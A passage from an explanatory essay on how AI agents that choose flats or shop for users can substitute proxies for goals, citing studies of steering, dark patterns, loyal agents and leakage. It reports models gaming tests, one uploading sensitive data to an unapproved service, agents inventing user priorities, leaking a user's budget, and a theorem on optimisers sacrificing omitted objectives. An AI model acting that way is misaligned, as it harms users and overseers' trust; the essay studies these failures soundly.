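| Rent per month | €1,000 | €1,200 |
| Star rating | 4.1 | 4.7 |
| Score for rent | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Score for rating | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.525 | 0.575 |

Equal weights favour flat D because they implicitly treat one star, the full range of ratings, as worth €400 a month, the full range of rents. Flat D's extra 0.6 stars therefore count as €240 a month, more than its extra €200 in rent.

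Suppose the parent says that avoiding a disturbed night is worth €20 and an extra star means two fewer disturbed nights a month. A star is then worth €40 a month. Flat D's extra 0.6 stars are worth only €24, so flat C is better by €176 a month. On the scales in the table, rent should have about 91 per cent of the weight and stars about 9 per cent.

Another fault of equal weights is that they depend on which other flats are listed. If the site adds a flat with 2.8 stars, the range of ratings doubles. A star is now worth €200 under equal weights, and flat C wins by €80. A flat that the parent would never rent has changed the choice between C and D. Under the rule, a star is still worth €40.

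People make a related mistake when they set weights themselves. A wider range needs a larger weight, as it did for evenings with the child, but people adjust too little for it. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) compared three ways of asking people for weights. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not depend on the range. In Baron's description, they judged holidays in a job offer no more important when the range went from 10–20 days to 5–25. People did better when they traded one attribute off against another, or compared the swing from worst to best on each, but they still adjusted too little. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* also found too little adjustment with both methods it tested, although inferring the weights by regression reduced the error.

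The assistant should therefore ask the parent about a trade-off, such as how much cheaper a flat would have to be if noise woke them five nights a month, rather than ask them to rate the importance of sleep from 1 to 10. An answer of €100 implies €20 a night, and the assistant can then ask about ten nights. If the parent says €110, either the later nights bother them less or their answers express only a general dislike of noise. A third question should settle which.

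The range may matter most when people don't know what a number means. In a study that Baron reviews, Beattie and Baron found that ranges affected trade-offs when the attributes were arbitrary numbers, such as a test score, but found no effect when people could see how the attributes related to what they cared about. Another study found range effects even with meaningful attributes, and Baron could not say why the two disagreed. Still, a star rating is much closer to an arbitrary number than a count of disturbed nights is, so a user who hasn't learned what a star means for sleep may well judge a rating of 4.1 by comparing it with the others on the page.

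An assistant could skip the questions and supply the €20 itself, but the parent's price for a night's sleep might then depend on how the prompt describes them, which it shouldn't. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) measured how much compensation language models require before accepting an inconvenience for a user, such as a longer route, and found that changing the description of the user's background could change the outcome greatly. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred what models would pay for features of a trip and found that positive framing could raise the amounts considerably.

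### When to replace the proxy

Suppose the landlord now answers, and a tenant's diary shows 14 disturbed nights a month in flat C and 2 in flat D. The difference of 12 nights is worth €240, so flat D is the better choice by €40 after the extra rent. The correct weight for stars had led to the wrong flat. Two nights per star may be right on average but far off for these two buildings.

Equal weights also put flat D ahead by €40, but only by luck, because they set the value of a star at ten times what it was worth to the parent. With different noise levels, the same weights would have put the wrong flat first.

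Direct evidence also changes how much of the decision depends on sleep. If disturbed nights ranged from 0 to 20 across the flats on the page, that range would be worth €400, the same as the range of rents. A parent who feels sleep matters as much as money would then be right. The mistake was to give that much weight to stars, which carry little information about sleep.

An important goal can therefore almost disappear from the comparison when its proxy is weak and weighted accordingly. Stars get 9 per cent of the weight because they are a poor guide to noise, and an assistant that showed only the final weights would make the parent look indifferent to sleep. When a goal matters a lot but its proxy gets little weight, that is a strong sign that the assistant should look for a better proxy.

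As with questions to the user, the search is worth the effort only if the answer could change the choice. Flat D costs €200 a month more, so it is the better choice only if flat C has more than ten extra disturbed nights a month. The ratings predict a difference of 1.2 nights, but that average could come from a nine-in-ten chance of no difference and a one-in-ten chance of a 12-night difference. Finding out would then have a one-in-ten chance of saving €40 a month. Over a two-year lease, the expected gain is 0.1 × €40 × 24, or €96, which easily justifies a message to the landlord but perhaps not a paid noise survey.

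If flat D instead cost €700 more, no evidence about noise could justify choosing it, because avoiding even 30 disturbed nights a month is worth only €600 to this parent.

### Columns that serve several objectives

A star may be a sign of several things the parent cares about. Tenants also give stars to landlords who repair the boiler quickly. Suppose that an extra star means three fewer days a month of waiting for repairs, and that each such day costs the parent €5. This adds €15 to the €40 for sleep, so a star is worth €55. In general, an attribute's weight is the sum of its contributions to every objective:

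wᵢ = v₁b₁ᵢ + v₂b₂ᵢ + … + vₘbₘᵢ

Here vⱼ is the value of one unit of objective j, and bⱼᵢ is how much that objective changes for each unit of attribute i. With eight columns and four objectives, there are up to 32 links. A user who weights the columns directly has to judge all the links at once, multiply each by the value of its objective, and add up the results in their head.

In *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, Butler, Dyer and Jia studied an alternative to weighting attributes directly. The decision maker first identifies the objectives behind the given attributes, then uses each option's attributes to predict how it will do on each objective, and states preferences only over the objectives. In the paper's simulations, this led to less error than direct weighting, except when there were few attributes and objectives.

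The exception makes sense because each link is another judgment that could be wrong, and with only two columns the extra judgments may add more error than they remove. A simulation also cannot show whether real people can estimate the links well. For example, the parent probably has no idea how many disturbed nights correspond to a star.

But the assistant can estimate the links so that the parent doesn't have to. The parent knows how much a bad night matters to them, and the assistant may be able to learn the links from reviews, noise maps or tenants' complaints. This division of work fits the advice in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015), which counts the overweighting of proxies among the biases that are hard to correct. The paper recommends either avoiding proxies or building a model that connects them to the fundamental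 objectives, and then asking for weights only on the objectives.

### Measures that leave something out

The rule requires some measure, however indirect, of every objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when some objectives have no measure. It uses "proxy" in a different sense, for a measure that accurately captures some of what a person values and omits the rest.

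In one model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a goal that mentions only some of the attributes. The machine improves its performance on this goal step by step, as far as it can, and gives no weight to the other attributes.

If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, so it would not yet have settled.

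This may be harmless if the minimum isn't very bad. The main theorem shows when it is disastrous. The condition is that, for every level of well-being, the set of possible states at least that good is bounded and contains its boundary. The machine will then eventually push the person's well-being below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, the machine could pursue some incomplete goal without this guaranteed loss. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. The person gains less and less from what the machine keeps increasing, while what it uses up becomes more and more valuable.

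Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a service that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can total at most 100, a limit that represents finite attention and space. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. The table works through this example from an invented starting point and assumes that none of the four can fall below zero.

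| | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout. The total value rises at first, which would make the goal look like a good one early on, but then falls below where it started. The floor at zero limits the loss here.

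One remedy is for the machine to leave everything the proxy doesn't mention unchanged, so that any gain in its score is a real gain. But there may be no gain to make. In the table, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 each leaves no room for more revenue or quality. It is also hard to make a machine preserve many things that nobody has written down.

The other remedy is to keep changing the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained for each unit of resources spent on it. At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and quality but about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so it is right to pursue the first pair. Midway, all four are 0.1, and the designers should stop the system. Changing the goal works only if the system wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for people to react. If it might destroy diversity for no benefit, the safest plan in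 the model is to switch it off immediately. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state, as long as the goal at each step includes the most and least sensitive attributes and everything else stays fixed.

Most of these assumptions fail for a single purchase. The flats already exist, and an assistant that ranks them by rent and stars doesn't make any of them noisier. At worst, it chooses the worst flat on the list. The trade-off may also not exist, since a well-built block can be both highly rated and quiet. Nor can the assistant leave unmentioned things as they were, because moving house changes nearly everything at once.

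The model fits better when an agent can change what is on offer. An agent told to lower the rent when negotiating the lease could give up the landlord's duty to repair the heating, then the notice period, then the parking space. The first remedy makes sense here, because the parent can tell the agent to change only the rent in the lease. The model also fits a market in which thousands of agents choose by star rating, because landlords would then have good reason to spend money on ratings instead of soundproofing.

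*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related danger for long-running agents when the measure gives a small reward for a means as well as a large reward for the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but the agent must then wait 1,000 steps before it can earn more, while staying at the means earns 5 points a step. The goal then averages about 0.1 points a step, so an agent maximising its average reward never leaves the means. A flat search ends when the parent signs, which removes most of this danger, but an agent that earned credit for each viewing would have a reason to keep arranging them.

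### What the assistant should tell the user

When the assistant relies on a proxy, it should state the link in a form the user can argue with. For flats C and D, before the landlord's answer, it could show this:

| | For flats C and D |
|---|---|
| Goal | Undisturbed sleep, in disturbed nights a month |
| Proxy | Star ratings from earlier tenants |
| Reason for the link | People who sleep badly in a flat tend to rate it lower |
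| Strength of the link | About two fewer disturbed nights per extra star; a rough guess |
| Where it breaks | Tenants also rate kitchens and landlords; heavy sleepers don't notice noise; a bar may have opened since the reviews |
| What would change the choice | C is ahead by €176 a month. D would win if C had more than ten extra disturbed nights |

The strength is the hardest entry to fill in honestly. A model can easily write "two nights per star" without evidence, so the assistant has to say whether the figure comes from data or is a guess. Here, a guess is enough to show that stars alone can't justify flat D, because each star would have to mean nearly 17 fewer disturbed nights to make up for €200 in rent, which isn't believable.

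The last row is the most useful to the parent because it shows what they need to find out. A single set of weights may not show how easily a choice would change. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) used importance scores from language models as weights for hospital decisions. One method used the average scores, and another allowed for their uncertainty. The two methods led to different choices in ten of sixteen comparisons for outpatient clinics and in five of six for emergency departments. If an assistant gets different answers from such a check, it should show both options and the assumption behind the difference.

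The evidence that such statements improve decisions is limited and indirect. Baron describes a study in which DeKay and McClelland gave people summaries of how endangered species matter to their ecosystems. People then relied less on superficial attributes such as a species' similarity to humans. The researchers argued that people had been using those attributes because they lacked information about ecological effects, their main concern.

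This is encouraging because people relied less on an easily judged cue once they knew more about what they cared about. But the summaries gave information about the goal itself, as the tenant's diary does. A warning that stars are a weak sign of quiet gives the parent less information. The result also shows a change in what people took into account, not that they chose better. Since the bias is hard to correct, a parent may still be drawn to the 4.7 rating after reading that a star is worth €40.

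An assistant can reduce this risk by doing the multiplication itself and showing "about one fewer disturbed night a month" next to flat D, with the rating in smaller type. It should not assume that a user who likes the explanation has benefited from it. To test whether the explanation improves decisions or only increases trust, an experimenter could give some users a correct link and others a plausible but false one, then compare their choices with noise records that none of them had seen. If both groups follow the assistant equally often, the explanation has made the assistant more persuasive without helping users judge it.

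### Testing language models for the same bias

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether language models overweight proxies. The models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop gave star ratings a heavy weight that looks excessive, but the experiment did not establish how much better higher-rated products were on what the buyer cared about, so it can't show that the weight was too large.

The human result may not carry over to models either. People care less about price and more about quality when buying for pleasure than when buying for practical use, but *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) found both changes in only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue, and the reverse of both in 12 per cent. All the models preferred lower prices and higher quality, even where they weighted the two differently from people.

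*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) has some of what a test would need. It gives models an objective, such as the best five-year outcome for a patient, and options with four attributes. In the control versions, an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, replaces the drug's durability. A test with flats could include the thickness of the border around the listing's photo as the irrelevant attribute. Any weight the model gave the border would show how much it responds to an attribute merely because it is listed.

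To repeat the 1987 design, an experimenter would first offer the model many pairs of flats described by rent and disturbed nights, and estimate from its choices how many euros it gives up to avoid a night. The second set of pairs would show rent and stars, with a statement of how stars relate to disturbed nights. The bias is the ratio

R = (euros per star) / (euros per night × nights per star)

A model that follows the rule has an R of 1. If a model pays €20 to avoid a night and €90 for a star that saves two nights, its R is 90/40, or 2.25.

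The experimenter could then vary the link to find out which explanation fits. The next table shows what a star should be worth under each explanation, assuming that a night is worth €20 and a flat with 4.8 stars always has two disturbed nights a month. The €150 is an arbitrary example of a weight based on a general feeling about sleep.

| Disturbed nights at 3.8 stars | The rule, or a best guess | Worst case | Relative importance |
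|---|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | €40 | €40 | €150 |
| Always 6 | €80 | €80 | €150 |
| Anything from 0 to 8, averaging 4 | €40 | €120 | €150 |

A model that weights the proxy by relative importance would hardly respond to a change in how the proxy relates to the goal. The rule and the best guess give the same figures here because each disturbed night counts equally. Telling them apart would require a user for whom each additional disturbed night is worse than the last.

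The experimenter should shuffle the order of the flats and watch for models that decide on one attribute alone, as some did in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* If a model always takes the cheaper flat, its choices don't give a meaningful price for a star. The form of the answer should also stay the same in both sets of pairs, because the students studied by Huber and colleagues expressed the same company's values differently depending on whether they chose, rated or matched options.

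The way the prompt presents the link probably matters most. If it states that a night is worth €20 and a star saves two nights, a current model may just multiply to get €40. So the experimenter should also run one version that puts the link in a document the model has to read, and another that leaves it out and afterwards asks the model for its own estimate. An R near 1 in the first version and far above 1 in the others would mean the model can apply the rule but doesn't do so unprompted. In that case, having an assistant write down the link before it ranks anything might be enough to correct the weights.

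## Keeping to the user's objective while searching and buying

An agent can start with the right objectives, measures and weights and still buy the wrong thing, because it has to use pages designed by other people, who often earn more from some options than from others. A letting site might list flats from paying agencies first and reveal the service charge only on the last page. Even if everything on the site is true, the parent's agent may drift away from what the parent asked for.

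### The same shop with and without steering

*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) measures this drift in nine mock marketplaces modelled on real platforms for things like short-term lodging, groceries and freelance services. An agent receives a request, browses freely and places an order. Each request combines hard requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, with preferences, such as the lightest one. Exactly one product in each catalogue meets every requirement and is best on every preference, so the right answer doesn't depend on how the preferences are weighted, and a program can check the order.

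Every task comes in two versions with the same request, products and prices. In the matched control, the shop is neutral. In the other version, the shop uses eight kinds of steering to favour six randomly chosen products, never including the best one. The steering changes only the order, emphasis and timing of true information.

Five models attempted 52 tasks three times in each version, with about 70 products per task. They bought the best product in 78.6 per cent of runs in the neutral shops and 17.3 per cent in the steered ones. Even the strongest of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, fell from 91.0 to 53.8 per cent. Purchases of the six favoured products rose from 1.3 to 62.8 per cent of runs, so the errors weren't random.

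Li and colleagues also switched on one kind of steering at a time in their general retail shop. They ran GPT-5.6-Sol 60 times under each condition, at a low reasoning level.

| Steering in use | Runs that bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Sponsored products near the top | 38 |
| Ranking that puts favoured products first | 45 |
| Full price shown only on the product page | 50 |
| Preselected extras and upgrades | 54 |
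| Discount badges and reference prices | 56 |
| Extra steps to reach other products | 57 |
| Trust badges and prominent reviews | 58 |
| Low-stock and popularity notices | 59 |
| All eight together | 31 |

Which product the agent saw first affected its choices much more than how the shop praised the products. Discount badges, which attracted agents in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' 14 tasks, reduced this agent's correct purchases by only four. The smallest differences in the table could be due to chance.

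The favoured products in *CAVEAT* are always worse than the best one, so these figures don't estimate how often agents fail on real sites. A real promoted product may suit the buyer well. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues, with 2,012 people, in which a persuasive conversation led many more of them to choose sponsored e-books. Their preference for keeping the book over receiving a dollar did not decline significantly. But in *CAVEAT*, the runs that missed the best product averaged about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the purchase served the user's preferences. The scale is harsh on partial successes, but few of these runs can have been near misses.

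### Stopping the search early

After reading 200 runs, Li and colleagues suspected that agents stop searching too soon. To test this, they moved one inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top. Agents opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs when it was in its usual place, but never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they opened the page in all 60 runs and bought the product in 48. Fifteen extra visits can't account for 48 extra purchases, so the slot also affected what agents did after opening the page.

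The problem was worse in a harder set of five tasks, each with 2,112 products on 88 pages. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 90 per cent of runs in the neutral shop. In all 50 runs in the steered shop, it bought a product from the first page that met the requirements but wasn't the best. The agent was able to look further, since the best product wasn't on the first page of the neutral shop either, but it stopped when the first page was filled with acceptable promoted products.

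This is mostly not proxy substitution, because an agent that compares the weights of three laptops is using the right measure on too few laptops. It would be substitution if the agent treated the sponsored slot as a sign of quality, which the experiment can't rule out. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could move only the sponsored label between conditions and have the agent read the same product pages in both.

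Agents also stop early, without comparing offers, when nobody is directing them. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had customers' agents exchange messages with businesses' agents in a simulated market. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards and invented reviews, yet in some conditions it took the first offer every time.

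When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, the customers' total gain (the value of what they got minus the price) fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

### Adding a priority the user never stated

Agents often restated the user's preferences correctly but then ranked products as if one preference took priority. Li and colleagues tested where this priority came from by swapping the order of two preferences, such as a lighter laptop and longer battery life. They ran GPT-5.6-Sol 50 times with each order on the large catalogues, again with high reasoning effort.

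The assistant never found the product that was best on both preferences. In 45 of 50 runs, it bought the product that was best on the first-named preference among those it had inspected. When the order of the preferences was reversed, it did so in 41 of 50. It explained that the user wanted to prioritise whichever preference came first, although the request did not rank them.

The agent didn't need to guess which strength mattered more, because a laptop with both was further down the list. People often mention the most important thing first, so a human shop assistant might make the same guess. An agent that has seen only laptops with one strength each needs some way to choose, but it should tell the user when it is guessing.

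Kilograms and hours of battery life directly measure what the user asked for, so the agent didn't substitute a proxy in this case. It made up how much each one mattered to the user, which can do just as much damage. If an agent prioritizes whichever goal comes first, a parent who types "low rent and quiet nights" could end up in a noisier flat than one who types "quiet nights and low rent".

### Buying before the facts are settled

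In 23 runs, the agent found the best product and then rejected it because it had misread, forgotten or misjudged a fact. Most often it confused the list price with the price the user would pay. The agents often succeeded in repeat runs under the same conditions, so they were capable of getting these facts right.

Li and colleagues then tested late pricing alone. The search results showed the true price of a product's basic version, but the price of the version the user needed appeared only on the product page. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, and each time it was the product with the late price.

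In the study's clearest proxy substitution, the agent uses the starting price instead of the full price, even though the full price is one click away. A user who sees only the finished order may never know. With flats, a €90 service charge on flat A would make it more expensive than flat B. If the agent forgets a price it has already read, that is an ordinary mistake rather than a substitution.

An agent told to check the price may still accept an overcharge. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) inflated the total at a mock checkout by 20 per cent. Their detailed instructions told agents to compare the total with the items, shipping, taxes and discounts, and to stop if it didn't match. GPT-5.1 still went ahead every time it reached the checkout, and four other models did so in 75 to 90 per cent of cases. GPT-5.1 caught larger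 discrepancies more often.

The same detailed rules worked much better against items that the shop had slipped into the cart. With only a general warning about untrustworthy websites, all five models bought the extra items every time they got that far. With the detailed rules, they did so in 11 to 27 per cent of cases. An unwanted item is visible on the page, but noticing a wrong total requires adding up the prices. The rules also reduced the share of these tasks that GPT-5.1 completed, from 53 per cent with the general warning to 9 per cent.

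### Fixing the objective and verifying the choice

Li and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a harness, which is software around a model that structures how it works. It has the agent proceed roughly as follows:

1. Before opening the shop, the agent writes down the hard requirements, the preferences and only those priorities that the user stated. This specification stays fixed.
2. While browsing, it keeps known, unknown and conflicting facts apart, and never counts a missing fact in a product's favour.
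3. If the user wants the best product available, it goes through all the results under one search, filter and sort order. It records the total number of products or pages as evidence.
4. It excludes a product only for failing a requirement, or because another product is at least as good on every preference and better on one.
5. It submits the remaining candidates to a verification tool, which withholds approval if the search is incomplete or an unresolved fact could change the choice.
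6. Just before paying, it checks again that the product on the screen is the approved one.

The harness takes time, so any improvement might come simply from the assistant working longer. To check this, the researchers also put much the same advice into the prompt, without the written specification or the verification tool.

| Best product bought in the steered shop | Usual setup | Advice in the prompt | Harness |
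|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra, low effort, 20 shop tasks | 11.7% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol, high effort, five hard tasks | 0% | 13.3% | 80.0% |

The advice alone nearly doubled the number of steps, and the harness multiplied it by 2.3. This small difference in steps came with a large difference in results, so the harness's structure seems to matter more than the extra work.

On the hard tasks, each run three times, the specification alone led to the best product in one of 15 runs (6.7 per cent) and the verification tool alone in ten (66.7 per cent). The specification could hardly have done better there, because an agent that stops on the first page won't find the best product however well it remembers the request. It may matter more in a small shop. An assistant could also show the parent the specification before searching and ask whether it includes anything they didn't ask for.

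The harness helped a weaker model only slightly. On 16 of the shop tasks, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model small enough to run on a user's own machine, never bought the best product without the harness and bought it in only 4.2 per cent of runs with it. Li and colleagues then trained the model in two stages. It first learned from recordings of GPT-5.6-Sol following the procedure in an unrelated mock shop. It then attempted laptop tasks itself and learned what Sol would have done at each point it reached, including after its own mistakes.

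Training raised the result to 22.9 per cent on the 16 tasks, none of which involved laptops. On four lodging tasks, the trained model succeeded in two of 12 runs and the untrained one in none. So a model can partly learn the procedure, but a small model still fails too often to buy unsupervised.

### Whether more capable models solve the problem

In the steered retail shop, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in 51.7 per cent of runs at low reasoning effort and 90.0 per cent at high effort. Larger models in the GPT-5.6 family also did better. At low effort, Luna, the smallest, never bought the best product, and Terra did so in 11.7 per cent of runs. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were at or near zero, so newer generations have improved.

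This improvement did not carry over to the hard tasks, where the same model at the same high effort fell from 90 per cent with about 70 products to zero with 2,112. The size of the catalogue can't be the whole reason, because the model handled the large catalogue well in the neutral shop. It was also able to cope with steering, since it reached 80 per cent with the harness. More reasoning improved its choices but didn't make it go to the next page of results. GPT-5.6 dates from July 2026 and newer models may do better, but they would need to pass a test of this size before anyone could rely on capability alone.

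Earlier research suggested that more capable agents were more susceptible to dark patterns, which are page designs meant to trick or pressure users. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on 700 web tasks containing these patterns. On the main set of 600 tasks, the patterns worked on people 31 per cent of the time and on agents 60 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the agent. They worked on the smallest Qwen-2.5-VL model 38.5 per cent of the time and on the largest 73.7 per cent of the time. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash more reasoning raised the rate from 37.6 to 71.2 per cent.

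Part of that rise probably reflects agents getting far enough through a task, for example to the checkout, to be tricked. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7 per cent of the tasks, and in about half of its attempts it neither succeeded nor fell for the pattern. *CAVEAT* reports a similar result for GPT-5.6-Luna, which rarely bought a favoured product but also almost never bought a good one.

More reasoning can still backfire. In one of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks, a pop-up urged the agent to buy an air fryer before it was gone forever. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and chose a different air fryer. With much more reasoning, Gemini also closed the pop-up, but later recalled it as a possible clue that the product was worthwhile and bought the advertised air fryer.

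### When the objective has no column

Every preference in *CAVEAT* concerns something the shop displays, such as weight or price. The tasks test whether an agent keeps to a measurable objective, but not whether it can pursue one that can't easily be measured.

If the specification is wrong, the harness could even make a bad choice look well founded. For example, if the agent writes down only rent, distance and star rating, the fourth step excludes flat B, which is worse on all three. The agent can then search every page and verify every number, but still sign the lease for the flat above the bar.

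If the specification instead lists "undisturbed sleep" and "evenings with the child", the agent doesn't know how noisy each bedroom is and has to ask before it can finish. Once it has the answers, it still has to choose between flat A, which is cheaper, and flat B, which is better for sleep and evenings. Neither flat is better on everything, so the agent has to use the parent's trade-offs or ask for them. This situation never arises in *CAVEAT*, because one product is always best on everything.

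*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a non-numerical check for when a user with a known concern has delegated a purchase and doesn't want to be interrupted. A separate, cheaper model reads only the concern and the product information, and judges whether there is positive evidence that the product resolves the concern. If there isn't, the agent may at most ask the user to confirm. This model never sees the instruction to complete the purchase, which should make it less likely to approve the product too easily. It could still accept the phrase "a peaceful retreat" as evidence of quiet.

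### Training agents to protect the user's interest

Unlike a shop page, a landlord can ask questions and make claims during a negotiation. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a loyal agent as one that doesn't leak information the other side could exploit and doesn't let manipulative input change its decisions. In one of the paper's rental negotiations, GPT-5.5 disclosed the user's budget and lease constraints.

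They wrote 10,298 test and training cases, covering situations from bargaining to financial advice. To train against leaks, they had another model play the other side and guess private facts from the agent's reply. The reward was

R = U − 0.5 × L, where L = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

U is the progress on the user's task, from 0 to 1. Each private fact has a weight w, from 1 to 3, for how damaging its disclosure would be, and a score s for how fully the other side could recover it. Suppose the parent's secrets are their highest acceptable rent (weight 3), their moving deadline (2) and their current address (1). A reply that gives away only the deadline has an L of 2/6, which lowers the reward from 0.67 to 0.50 if U is 0.67.

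In the manipulation tasks, the agent had to choose an option using evidence that included planted claims, such as invented endorsements. Training rewarded the agent for choosing the option that the genuine evidence supported, with a bonus for giving reasons based on that evidence.

| | Leakage before | Leakage after | Right decisions before | Right decisions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 53.7% | 65.7% |
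| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.6% | 71.3% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.6% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.5, not trained this way | 19.3% | – | 84.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, not trained this way | 11.3% | – | 87.9% | – |

After training, the agents leaked less secret information and made more progress on the task. They made false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 per cent of sampled replies, at similar rates before and after training. The two models that Huang and colleagues tested kept more than four fifths of their reduction in leakage when a different model played the other side.

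Prompting models to be loyal raised Qwen3-4B's share of right decisions to 73.2 per cent, more than training did, but slightly lowered GPT-5.5's. Training Qwen3-4B on mathematics greatly improved its maths but worsened its decisions under manipulation, so better reasoning doesn't by itself make a model loyal.

The trained agents' main remaining fault on decisions was what Huang and colleagues call decision drift, in which an agent ignored the invented claims but still drew the wrong conclusion from the genuine evidence. This matters here because the steering in *CAVEAT* contains no false claims. Training an agent to disregard a fake endorsement may do nothing to stop it from buying the first acceptable laptop.

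### What a fuller description gives away

Telling an agent what a buyer wants helps it choose, but can also help the seller. *When Agents Shop for You* tested how much a seller could learn from the buyer's agent alone. The agent shopped for headphones on behalf of an invented person, such as a graduate student or a serious audiophile. The researchers assigned each person a maximum price between $50 and $500 and hid it from the agent. In a comparison condition, they gave the agent only a dollar budget and told it to keep the amount secret. A separate model then estimated the buyer's limit from the conversation with the seller.

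The slope in the next table is the average number of dollars the guess rose for each extra dollar in the real limit. A slope of 1 means the guess rose, on average, by as much as the limit did.

| What the buyer's agent knew | Average guess for the $50 buyer | Average guess for the $500 buyer | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the person | $88 | $510 | 1.00 |
| The same, with personal details cut from the conversation afterwards | $91 | $486 | 0.93 |
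| A description without any words about money | $142 | $520 | 0.85 |
| A secret budget | $111 | $222 | 0.21 |

Removing the personal details hardly helped, because the agent's behaviour also revealed what kind of buyer it was shopping for. An agent shopping for the student deliberated over a $40 difference, while one shopping for the audiophile asked about technical specifications and didn't object to the most expensive model.

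The experiment doesn't quite establish the paper's conclusion that no privacy instruction can close this channel, because only the agents with a secret budget were told to keep anything confidential. The buyer, the seller and the guesser were also all the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which may be unusually good at interpreting its own behaviour. The study measures what leaks but not what the leak costs the buyer, since the seller never used the guesses to raise a price.

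The paper proposes three defences but doesn't test them. An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic query, the agent could present a different persona in each session, or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to one person. Each would reduce personalisation somewhat.

For the parent, the intermediary looks the most practical. One assistant can keep the full list of objectives and compare the flats, while a separate agent with no information about the family writes to the landlords. That agent needs to ask questions almost any tenant might ask, such as which way the bedroom faces and when the bar closes. Keeping the family's information private matters little if the rent is fixed, but if it is negotiable, a landlord who learns how much the parent values quiet evenings has a reason to charge more for flat B.

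## Checking finished work against the goal

Suppose the agent signs the lease for flat B and reports that it has written to twelve landlords, arranged three viewings and finished the job. This could all be true even if the upstairs neighbour's washing machine wakes the parent every night. Measures of completion, such as steps done, tickets closed, tests passed or a thumbs-up from the user, are available as soon as an agent stops working, but the parent will need weeks in the flat to learn how well they sleep there.

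### Why training and evaluation favour completion

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at tasks and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can easily do the scoring if the outcome is checkable, such as the answer to a sum or whether code passes a test. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives documentation quality as an example of a goal that a program can't easily score (*Research Update*, 2025). METR therefore expected models to do better on work that a program can score.

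*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) points out that most coding benchmarks define success as passing an automatic check. These benchmarks give an agent no credit for asking a good question or warning of a risk. The theory of omitted objectives predicts that an agent optimized hard enough for the score will sacrifice what the score leaves out.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI blamed some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour on "overeagerness to complete the task". In about one in 400 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the model did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. OpenAI's account fits the explanation from training, but it doesn't show that automatic rewards caused the eagerness.

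### Code that passes its tests

Software is a good place to measure the gap between finishing a task and meeting its goal, because researchers can run automatic tests on the work and also ask an expert to judge it. METR did both in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38 per cent of runs, the agent's code passed the tests that human developers had written for the same tasks. METR's reviewers then read 15 of the submissions and found none that the projects could have used without changes.

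Four of those 15 passed every test. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that such submissions needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, while the original developers took 1.3 hours on a typical task. Passing the tests therefore indicated that much of the work was done, but not that it was finished.

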